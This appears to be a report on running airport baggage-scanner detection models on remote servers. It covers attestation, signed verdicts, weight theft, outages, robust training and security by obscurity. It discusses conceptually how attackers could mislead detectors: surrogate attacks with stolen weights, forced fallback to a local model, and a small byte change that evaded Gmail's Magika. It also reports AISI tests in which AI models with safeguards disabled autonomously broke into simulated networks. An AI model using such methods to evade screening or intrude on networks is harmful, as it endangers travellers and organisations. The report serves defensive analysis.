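Remote inference makes unapproved changes to the model easier to make and harder for the airport to see. If the model is inside the scanner, the airport can control when technicians install an update and record the installed file's hash. The operator of a model on a server could change its weights overnight, and the airport would see no difference except in the scanner's verdicts. A contract could require the operator to include the model's version with every verdict, but the airport would still have to trust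 that the reported version was correct.

The certifying authority could publish the hash of the approved model and require the server to run it in a secure enclave, the same technology that proved vulnerable inside a device. The enclave would sign an attestation that it was running a model with that hash, which the airport could check without receiving the weights. However, the operator has physical access to its own server and could forge an attestation with an attack like TEE.fail. Attestation would catch a careless update, but the authority would also have to inspect the server to rule out deliberate deception by the operator.

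### Checking a verdict the airport cannot reproduce

An airport needs its own copy of the model to rerun a disputed scan and check whether the result is the same. If it uses a remote model and the server returns only an alarm and a location, it also cannot tell how close the decision was. Nothing alerts the airport to a missed weapon, because the bag looks like any other that passed.

The airport can test the server with bags whose contents it knows. Suppose the model misses a fraction p of some type of threat. The chance that it finds all of n such items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

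p = 3 / n.

After 300 tests without a miss, the airport can be 95% confident that the model misses no more than 1% of similar items. At ten tests a day, this takes a month, and the count has to start again whenever the operator changes the model. The result applies only to items like those in the tests, so a model that detects 300 ordinary knives may still miss one beside an object designed to mislead it.

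The operator must not be able to recognise the tests. Inserting pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary bags would be easy, but an intruder could exploit this function in the same way as Rapiscan's training feature. Sending real test bags through the machine takes more work but avoids this risk.

To settle disputes about a particular bag, the certifying authority could keep its own copy of each approved model. The airport would save the scan and the server's result, which names the model version, and the authority would run the scan again on that version. This creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen, though one copy in a government laboratory is easier to guard than thousands in scanners. Small rounding differences between computers might occasionally change a result very close to the threshold, so a single mismatch would not prove that the operator had changed the model.

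In the Incheon system, CBP depends on images made by another country's airport, and Incheon's staff depend on CBP's decision because they cannot repeat it. CBP can open any bag after landing and compare the contents with the image. If it regularly did this with randomly chosen bags, it would learn how often its reviewers miss something and whether the images are genuine. A domestic airport that used remote inference could do the same with a small share of the bags that pass.

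### Authenticating scans and verdicts

Delta sends the Incheon images over a dedicated secure network, and Smiths Detection describes the transmission to CBP as secure. A protected connection keeps outsiders from reading or altering the data in transit, but it does not ensure that the image was genuine when it entered the network or that it belongs to the bag whose tag number came with it. If an insider at the airport attached a harmless bag's image to a smuggler's tag, the connection would deliver the false record unchanged.

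Digital signatures can close part of this gap. The holder of a secret key computes a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. For each bag, a protected chip in the scanner would sign

H(scan), bag number, time, counter,

where H(scan) is a hash of the image and the counter goes up by one with every bag. A server that received the same counter value twice would know that someone had resent an old scan, and a missing value would show that a scan had disappeared.

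The answer needs a signature too. The server would sign

H(scan), bag number, verdict, model version, time,

and the controller that steers the baggage belt would check this signature before it let the bag through. Including the hash ties the verdict to one image. Without it, an intruder on the airport's network could record a genuine "no alarm" for one bag and replay it for another. With it, the intruder could still block messages, but a bag without a valid verdict would go to inspection.

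These checks take little time. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a 240 MB scan takes about a quarter of a second, which requires 12 cm more belt. Managing the keys is harder. The airport has to replace them when it services a scanner, and a system that connects two countries needs an agreement on who issues them.

A signature covers only what the scanner recorded. If a baggage handler opens the suitcase after the scan and puts something in, the image, the signatures and the verdict remain valid.

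## Two failures of remote systems: Clearview AI's exposed code and the Collins Aerospace outage

Signatures protect scans and verdicts in transit, but they do not help if an intruder gets into the server or if the server stops responding. Two incidents outside security screening involved these kinds of failure. In 2020 Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, left its source code open to anyone who registered for an account. In 2025 ransomware disabled check-in software that several European airports shared.

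### Clearview AI's open repository

Clearview lets its customers, mainly police, upload a picture of a person and search for matches. According to TechCrunch's *Security lapse exposed Clearview AI source code* (2020), the company claimed to have 3 billion images, which it had copied from social media. The company keeps this database and customers search it over the internet through an app, so the arrangement resembles remote inference.

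Mossab Hussein, chief security officer at the Dubai firm SpiderSilk, found the server that stored Clearview's source code. The server was password-protected, but a wrong setting let anyone register as a new user and log in. The repository contained the code for the apps and some of the company's secret keys, which opened its cloud storage. Hussein found that this storage held finished apps for Windows, Mac, Android and iPhone, unreleased test versions, and about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building. He said the repository also held tokens that could have opened the company's Slack messages without a password.

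TechCrunch does not list the face-recognition model's weights or the photo database among the exposed material. But Hussein said the iPhone app needed no login, and he demonstrated it with a photo of Mark Zuckerberg. Someone with a copy of that app might have been able to query the service without being a customer.

It is unclear how long the server was open. TechCrunch reported only "for a time", and Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* calls the time limited. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that a full forensic audit had found no other unauthorised access and that the company had changed the keys. He also said the flaw had exposed no personally identifiable information or biometric identifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the videos of residents entering and leaving their building. He said the company had collected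 these with the management's permission to debug a prototype camera. Ton-That accused SpiderSilk of extortion, but TechCrunch reported that emails between the two companies suggested otherwise. Hussein had declined a reward because accepting it would have barred him from disclosing the flaw.

A scanner company could make the same mistake. Its source code, even without the weights, might reveal the network's architecture, the alarm threshold and how the software prepares each scan, which would help an attacker build a surrogate. If the code also contained a key to the storage that held the weights, one wrong setting could give an outsider everything needed for a white-box attack.

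Such mistakes are common. A report on protecting model weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the hosting site GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or key. It also mentions that a misconfigured server at Verkada, a security-camera company, exposed internal credentials in 2021 and gave access to customers' private data.

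### One model behind every checkpoint

If someone steals the weights from a remote server, they can design attacks on every scanner that uses the server, because all the verdicts come from the same model. A model installed in every scanner has the same weakness, and the defender has many more copies to guard.

Suppose that each of n installed copies has a probability p of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one leaks is

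1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of TSA's 2,360 lanes has a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 91%. With a risk of one in 100,000 per copy, it is about 2.3%. A server keeps the weights safer only if its own yearly risk is lower than this combined risk. It may not be, because people anywhere can try to break into a server over the network, while extracting weights from a scanner usually requires access to a machine.

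An intruder who controls the server can copy the weights, and could also make the server return "no alarm" for a particular bag without using an adversarial example. The verdict would still have a valid signature, because the server signs whatever it sends. An airport's test bags would not reveal the change if it affected only scans with a certain pattern, like the one the Secure 1000 team used to trigger their malicious software. Someone who tampered with a single scanner could do this in only one lane.

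The operator could limit the damage by running different models for different airports. Each model would need its own certification, though, and attacks designed against one would probably still work to some extent on the others.

### Replacing a leaked model

Clearview could make its leaked keys useless by issuing new ones, because a new key has nothing in common with the old one. Replacing a stolen detection model may be less effective. A new model trained on the same scans will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the thief can use the stolen model's weights as a surrogate for the new one. Judging by X-Adv's digital tests, replacing an undefended detector might remove only about a third of the attack's effect.

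The company can improve on this by training the new model to resist attacks designed on the old one, as PubDef does with public models. It can design these adversarial examples itself, without waiting for a real attack, because it has the same weights as the thief. Airports would still have to wait for the authorities to certify the replacement. Until then, officers could look at every image and search more bags by hand.

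Replacing the model would not recover any scans or source code the intruder had copied, and the new model would leak too unless the company found out how the intruder got in. The company may not even know it needs a new model, because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly.

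### What it takes to guard the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and described five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. The lowest level stops only amateurs, and each higher level adds to the protections of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; encryption keys in a managed system; outside security reviews |
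| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; a limit on queries per account; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; secure enclaves; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not in live use; eight independent layers |

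A company that runs a detection model for airports should aim for at least level 3, because checkpoints have to guard against terrorists and insiders. A model inside a scanner does not even meet the level 2 rule about local devices. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limiting access would probably be easier for a scanner company than for a large AI laboratory, where many researchers work with the same model.

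The experts also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the server. The idea seems to suit a scanner's server, which receives large scans and sends back tiny verdicts. If 2,360 lanes each scan a tray every 15 seconds and each signed verdict is 500 bytes, the server needs to send only about 79 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte language model would take 147 days.

But RAND had models of that size in mind, and detection models are much smaller. One with 50 million weights of four bytes each is 200 MB, less than a detailed CT scan of a suitcase. A thief using the whole connection could copy it in 42 minutes, and a more careful one using 1% of the connection would need about three days. The operator would therefore also have to check what leaves the server, for instance by letting only correctly formatted verdicts through.

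RAND's study covers only the theft of weights. It does not address how to protect source code, which Clearview exposed, or how to keep a service running.

### AI models that break into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest simulation so far. Two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Progress has been fast. A model first completed AISI's easier simulation only in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

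According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test's simulated company did sensitive commercial research, and its network had separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started without a login and had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section. They formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

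The conditions favoured the models in several ways, and each bears on a scanner's server.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models, which an attacker using the public versions would have to get around. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects similar abilities to appear in downloadable models during 2027, and people who run such models can remove their safeguards.

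The network had automated protection software but no staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Each run took 15 hours, so an alert security team would have had time to intervene. Unusual traffic should also be easy to spot on a server that normally receives only scans and sends only verdicts.

A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, giving them more initial access than AISI intended. Someone who takes over a checkpoint scanner would have a similar advantage, because the scanner is already connected to the server. If that connection accepts only scans, there is much less to attack than in a company network full of Windows machines. However, the engineers who train the scanner's model probably work on a company network like that, and an intruder could look for the weights there.

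The test network also lacked one of Windows' built-in protections and the latest security updates, and it had no real users. Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

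The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A scanner company can do this only if the authorities certify the detection model separately from the rest of the server's software, so that security updates don't need new approval. Companies can also use AI to find their own mistakes. In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for wrong settings in its research platform. A similar check might have found Clearview's open registration.

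An attack can also take a service offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said a recent cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was "AI-enabled", and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. Losing a scanner's server for a week would be a serious problem for an airport, even if the attackers stole nothing.

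### Four days without shared check-in software

Collins Aerospace, a US company, supplies airports with MUSE, a system that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. An attack on MUSE came to light late on Friday 19 September 2025. The attack disrupted airports including Heathrow, Berlin Brandenburg, Brussels and Dublin, according to Computer Weekly.

*Ransomware Attack Disrupted Airports Across Europe, Cyber Agency Confirms* (Jackson, 2025) reports that staff went back to checking in passengers by hand, in some cases with pen and paper. Collins' parent company, RTX, said that the attack affected only electronic check-in and baggage drop and that manual check-in could reduce the impact. Brussels still cancelled 60 flights for Monday 22 September and asked for a 50% cut in capacity, according to Verdict. British Airways kept operating at Heathrow with a backup system while other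 airlines struggled.

The disruption lasted at least until the following Tuesday. According to the timeline in *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*, the operator of Dublin Airport said on 23 September that it had no date for a fix.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that ransomware at an outside supplier had caused the disruption. teiss' *Ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace triggers flight disruptions across Europe* quotes an agency spokesperson saying it could not yet share further details. Security researchers identified the ransomware as a variant of HardBit, which Verdict describes as "incredibly basic" but effective. If they were right, even an unsophisticated attacker could have disrupted airports in four countries.

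MUSE does not screen bags, so the outage cannot show how often a scanner's server would fail or how long repairs would take. But one supplier's failure did disrupt airports in several countries on the same day, and a manual fallback may keep an airport open while some flights are still cancelled. British Airways' experience also suggests that a separate backup can greatly reduce disruption.

A scanner outage would be worse than a check-in outage in one respect. An agent with a pen can do roughly what the check-in software does, only more slowly, but an officer who searches a bag by hand is doing a different job from a detection model and may miss different things. A mistake at a checkpoint could let a weapon onto a plane, which is more serious than the misdirected suitcase that might result from a mistake at check-in.

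### When a scanner loses its server

A checkpoint that cannot reach its server can stop the line, search every bag by hand, have officers read every image without the model's help, or switch to a weaker model on site. To compare the delays, suppose that 1,000 passengers arrive each hour and that the checkpoint can normally screen 1,200. If an outage lasts T hours and reduces the capacity to c passengers per hour, the queue grows to

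(1,000 − c) · T.

When the server returns, the checkpoint can shorten the queue by only 200 passengers an hour, because more passengers keep arriving. The capacities in the table are assumptions, and the outage lasts 30 minutes.

| Fallback | Passengers screened per hour | Queue at the end of the outage | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the line | 0 | 500 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
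| Search every bag by hand | 300 | 350 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Officers read every image | 900 | 50 | 15 minutes |
| Local model | 1,200 | None | None |

Stopping the line keeps weapons off planes, but it leaves a crowd of unscreened people waiting. Hand searches need no model, though an airport would have to find many more officers at short notice to avoid long queues.

Having officers read every image seems a good compromise for a short outage, because the scanner still works and only the model's marks are missing. This requires enough officers who are in practice, and an airport that had moved to "image on alarm only" lanes and reduced its staff might not have enough. Such an airport would depend far more on its server than one whose officers already look at every bag.

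A local model keeps the line moving at full speed, but someone who extracted it from a scanner could design an attack against it to use during an outage. They could also try to cause an outage by cutting the airport's connection. RAND describes a similar trick, the downgrade attack, in which an attacker forces two computers to use an older protocol version with known weaknesses. A checkpoint that adds a local model could therefore be as easy to get past as one with no remote model.

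The airport can reduce this risk by never relying on the local model alone. During an outage, officers could also look at every image, and the software could use a lower alarm threshold, although this would cause more false alarms. The airport could also keep the backup on a guarded server in its own building, so that a second-hand scanner would not contain it. The backup would then still work if the internet connection failed, but not if ransomware spread through the airport's network. The company could train the backup and the main model on different scans to make the backup a worse surrogate for the main model, but this would probably make the backup less accurate.

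Another option is to add a second remote server in a different data centre. Suppose each server is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But servers that share software, administrators or passwords can fail together. If one outage in ten affected both, the airport would have no working server for almost an hour a year. The second server also needs its own copy of the weights, and one of RAND's main recommendations is to keep copies on as few systems as possible.

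Whichever fallback an airport uses, the scanner can store the images it makes during the outage and send them to the server afterwards. A lane that scans 240 trays an hour at 144 MB each would need about 35 GB of storage per hour. If the server then detects a weapon in a bag that officers let through, the airport may still be able to find the passenger at the gate, or warn the crew if the plane has left.

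## The proposal to change the system's design instead of hardening the model

Remote inference makes a checkpoint depend on a network connection, and robust training can make a detector less accurate on ordinary bags, so a manufacturer that has adopted one of these defences has to decide whether it also needs the other. In the 2025 version of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations should first change the system around a model to make attacks less likely, and pay for a robust model only where the remaining risk justifies it. They do not discuss remote inference by name, so applying their argument to a scanner's server extends it.

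### Making attacks less likely

Raff and colleagues object that robust models are expensive to train. They say that training an ordinary model can cost up to $100,000 and that a robust one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Robust models are also usually less accurate, because they don't use weak clues that help with ordinary inputs but that an attacker could manipulate. In a survey they cite, only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the problem.

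The proposal includes cheaper measures, such as requiring customers to register or hold a key to use the model, adding hand-written rules that work independently of it, or retraining it every few months so that attacks designed on the old version stop working. An organisation can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are.

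A scanner's operator could register customers easily, but certification would slow down retraining. Random checks would also reveal little about very rare attacks. If n random searches find no attack, the operator can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below about 3/n. An airport would therefore have to search about three million randomly chosen bags without finding an attack to be that confident that attacks were rarer than one in a million.

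Raff and colleagues then look at eight reported cases and ask what would have helped. In one, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million on false invoices. The paper recommends registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. In another, researchers designed a printed hat patch that confuses face recognition. Raff and colleagues point out that such an obvious patch may draw attention to someone who wants to avoid it. Oddly shaped pieces of metal in a suitcase might also draw attention if an officer sees the scan.

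They consider white-box attacks impractical against the average company, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. A person who could secretly alter a hospital's medical images, for example, could change the patient's record instead. Someone who buys a scanner, by contrast, has full access to the detection model but none to the checkpoint they want to get past, so misleading the model may be one of their best options.

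The paper's exceptions cover this case. Robust models help most when an intruder has already stolen data, or when customers can reverse-engineer the product, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus program. Raff and colleagues saw no need for a robust model in Proofpoint's case, because other parts of the mail filter still worked. They also recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, for companies whose models become part of other firms' products, and for targets that offer attackers a high reward. Moving a detector to a server would make it much harder to reverse-engineer, but the manufacturer would still supply governments and face highly motivated attackers.

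### How much accuracy a robust model can lose

Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model and a robust one. Their equation uses these quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost through robust training, so the robust model's accuracy is A − z.
- p is the fraction of inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error on an attack.

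They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The two models then cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐ·p = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐ·p·(1 − A + z).

On each side, the first term is the cost of ordinary errors and the second is the cost of attacks. Collecting the terms gives

cₐ·p·(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)·z,

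and therefore

z = p·cₐ·A / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐ·p).

The robust model is cheaper if it loses less accuracy than this. The derivation starts from the paper's first equation because the second, as printed, appears to be missing a z.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula reduces to z = p·A. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model would need an accuracy of at least 94.05%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from earlier research, in which one robust model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, a rate few businesses face.

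### Invented values for a checkpoint

At a checkpoint, missing an attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, which is usually a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one bag in a million contains an attack and that missing it does a million times as much harm as an ordinary error. With A at 95%, the formula gives z = 0.95 / 2, or about 47 points.

Counting the errors in a million bags, one of which contains an attack, confirms this. The ordinary model makes about 50,000 ordinary errors and misses the attack, which counts as another 1,000,000, for a total of 1,050,000. A robust model with an accuracy of 47.5% makes 525,000 ordinary errors and has a 52.5% chance of missing the attack, which adds an expected 525,000 and gives the same total.

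No airport would install a detector that was wrong about half of all bags. The example mainly shows how strongly the answer depends on the cost ratio, which is a guess. It also shows a weakness in the formula, which uses a single accuracy figure for false alarms and missed weapons, although they have very different consequences.

Suppose the manufacturer moves the model to a server. Raff and colleagues, citing transfer experiments by Richards and colleagues, put the success rate of attackers with imperfect knowledge at 33% or lower. If hiding the weights cuts successful attacks to a third because two out of three attackers give up, p falls to one in three million and z to about 24 points.

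If all the attackers still come but two-thirds of their attempts to mislead the model fail, z is about 16 points. It is lower because every attacker still brings a weapon, and a less accurate detector is more likely to miss the weapon even when the attempt to mislead it fails. X-Adv's digital tests suggest that hiding the weights might prevent only about a third of the damage, in which case z would be about 32 points if all the attackers still came.

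Remote inference therefore weakens the case for robust training but does not eliminate it. With these values, a robust model that loses five points of accuracy is still worth using on a server.

### Using measured accuracy losses

Raff and colleagues' equation is too generous to robust models, which still make more errors under attack than on ordinary inputs. Suppose instead that a fraction s of attacks succeed against the ordinary model and a fraction r against the robust one. The robust model is then cheaper if

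cₐ·p·(s − r) > cₙ(1 − p)·z.

Experiments on image classifiers provide real values for s, r and z. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum tested nine transfer attacks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Without an attack, the undefended ImageNet models had an average accuracy of 75.8% and the defended ones 71.7%. Under attack, the undefended models misclassified 57.4% of images on average, while the defended ones misclassified 32.7%, even with the type of surrogate that worked best against them.

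The table combines their results with those of Sitawarin and colleagues, who developed PubDef. It keeps the invented cost ratio of a million to one.

| Robust model | Accuracy lost without an attack | Fewer errors under attack | Worth having if attacks are more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, ImageNet (Sitawarin and colleagues) | 17.4 points | 36.2 points | 1 in 2.1 million bags |
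| Average defended model, ImageNet (Fenaux and colleagues) | 4.1 points | 24.7 points | 1 in 6 million bags |
| Average defended model, CIFAR-10 (Fenaux and colleagues) | 6.3 points | 56.1 points | 1 in 9 million bags |
| PubDef, ImageNet (Sitawarin and colleagues) | 1.8 points | 63.0 points | 1 in 35 million bags |

None of these attacks used the target's weights, so the models in the table already had the protection a server provides. Robust training would still be worthwhile against very rare attacks. But if a missed attack were only a thousand times as bad as an ordinary error, attacks would have to be a thousand times as common to justify it. The results also come only from small changes to the pixels of photographs. To measure success, Sitawarin and colleagues counted only the most successful attack, while Fenaux and colleagues averaged the results of nine.

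X-Adv's robust detector lost no accuracy on ordinary scans. If the same held for a real scanner, any reduction in successful attacks would be a benefit, and the only drawback of hardening would be the cost of training and certification. Even if training cost $10 million, a hundred times Raff and colleagues' upper figure for an ordinary model, that would be about 0.6 cents per bag over a year if 2,360 lanes each scanned 2,000 bags a day.

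A manufacturer should still check which errors become more common. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model makes an ordinary mistake. A smuggler who packs an ordinary knife is doing this, and is more likely to succeed if a robust detector misses more ordinary knives. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy should be presumed to make a system less secure.

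The paper includes a dissent by Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, who argued that security also depends on how easily attackers can find an error, whether they can repeat it, and whether different models share it. A detector that misses one knife in twenty unpredictably is harder for smugglers to exploit than one that always misses a knife beside a particular object.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

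Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not have to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how the idea spread from cryptography to computer security in general.

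Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can help, since attackers must first work out what they are facing. They object to using secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding flaws that the owner could fix. The Secure 1000's designers seem to have made this mistake when they assumed attackers could not get a machine to practise on. A detector that fails as soon as someone obtains its weights has a similar problem, even if the weights are on a server.

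A company may also release the weights itself. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that Google's servers were running the same weights Google had released to the public. This let them carry out a white-box attack on a hosted model without breaking into anything. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file misled Magika 90% of the time. With Google's permission, they used the method to send malware through Gmail.

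The public release also helped the defence, because Nasr and colleagues used it to study the weakness and then worked with Google's engineers to deploy a hardened model. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against that model only 20% of the time.

### Comparing weights with a secret key

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's method can be public as long as its key stays secret. A manufacturer could argue that a detector's weights are its key, and publish the network's architecture and training method while keeping the weights on a server.

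*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Weights are hard to replace because a new detector needs training and certification, whereas a computer can generate a new cryptographic key almost instantly. Every answer from the server also reveals something about the weights, although the operator can limit how much.

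Weights also differ from keys in that an approximate copy is still useful to an attacker. With a modern cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit will not produce a readable message. A surrogate with only some of the weights' signs right still lowered the linear detector's score, and stolen weights remain useful as a surrogate after the operator switches to new ones.

Some researchers have tried to protect neural networks with a secret key, as in cryptography. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a defence with a public algorithm and a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to alter each image before it reaches the model, but changing the key means retraining the model. A scanner manufacturer would then probably have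 to get the model certified again.

*Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a way to build different keys into different copies of a network, so that attacks designed on one copy do not transfer to the others. Someone with access to a copy can still attack that copy by observing its answers. According to the paper, individual keys are impractical for mass-market products that sell for a few dollars. Scanners are expensive and there are far fewer of them, so a separate key for each airport might be affordable if authorities would certify the different versions.

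*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) points out that Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to withstand attackers who can probe it freely, and disputes that this should always be the rule. A server's operator can restrict their probing, for instance by limiting queries.

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate what a defender gains by hiding whether a model is robust. In one case, the best strategy was to use an undefended model about 22% of the time to keep attackers uncertain, which lowered the attackers' expected success by 0.34 percentage points. Across all the attacks they tested and both image collections, the gain was never more than about one percentage point. A manufacturer would therefore lose little by announcing that its detector is robust, and outside researchers could then check how well the training method works.

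### Whether to test with the weights

Researchers also disagree about whether to test a defence against attackers who have the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend it because a model that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand black-box ones, while the reverse does not follow. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) explains that an attacker who can compute gradients can always ignore them and use a black-box method. White-box tests also do not require guessing how good the attacker's surrogate will be.

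Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that this standard has held back useful defences. Reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect on its own, but let attack papers assume access that few attackers could get. In one such attack, a doctor or nurse with full access to a hospital's detection model hides improper access to patient records from it. The attacker also needs to know what is in the access log. The version with partial knowledge requires knowing about 25,000 entries a week, whereas a doctor who worked every day would see around 140. Eykholt and colleagues point out that anyone with the necessary access could probably bypass the model.

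The proposal favours defending the whole system over hardening the model, because attackers have to study a model before they can mislead it and often draw attention in the process. Sitawarin and colleagues likewise consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers have full knowledge of the model (the white-box assumption). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to evade detection. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier for attackers to make.

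Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option, but they cite Magika as an exception. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence about airport checkpoints, because a successful smuggler would not report the method and the airport might never discover it.

A model with hidden weights can still fail black-box tests. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests eleven kinds of attack on ballot-reading models without using the weights and finds that they can still succeed. Some other researchers have assumed that attackers would have the weights, because US voting standards forbid manufacturers to make their specifications proprietary.

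A white-box test can also make a model look safer than it is. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that adversarial training often leaves a model with gradients that no longer help the attack used in training. The attack then fails when a tester computes it on the model itself, but works better when the tester computes it on another model and transfers it to this one.

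A scanner manufacturer needs to test its detector with transfer and query attacks, which show how well it works while its weights are secret, and with white-box attacks, which show what protection would remain after a leak. If the detector does much worse in the white-box tests, the manufacturer is relying heavily on the server's security and should spend more on it.

### Combining remote inference with robust training

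Sitawarin and colleagues recommend using every available system-level defence, such as hiding the weights and monitoring queries, and then training the model against the attacks these defences cannot stop. They tested this with a query attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. One of the system-level defences added random noise to each query, which makes it harder for an attacker to measure the effect of a small change.

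| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy after an attack with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.2% |
| Random noise only | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| PubDef only | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| PubDef and random noise | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training and random noise | 85.0% | 78.9% |

PubDef gave little protection against queries on its own, but combining it with noise did better than either defence alone. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by about seven points, which might be too much for a scanner. It also works best on a server, because a device's owner might be able to turn the noise off.

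The choice between PubDef and ordinary adversarial training depends on how likely the weights are to leak. PubDef's accuracy on ImageNet under the best transfer attack was 63.0%, against 36.2% for ordinary adversarial training, but it falls to zero if the weights leak. Suppose that ordinary adversarial training did just as well after a leak as before, which is the most favourable assumption possible. If q is the chance that the attacker has the weights, PubDef still has the higher average accuracy under attack as long as

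63.0 · (1 − q) > 36.2,

which means a q below about 43%. A company that thought a leak that likely should not be running the server.

However, averages do not show how bad a leak would be, since it would expose every checkpoint that used the server. The operator could have a second model, trained to withstand white-box attacks, certified in advance and switch to it if a leak was discovered. It would have to store that model's weights separately so that one break-in did not expose both models.
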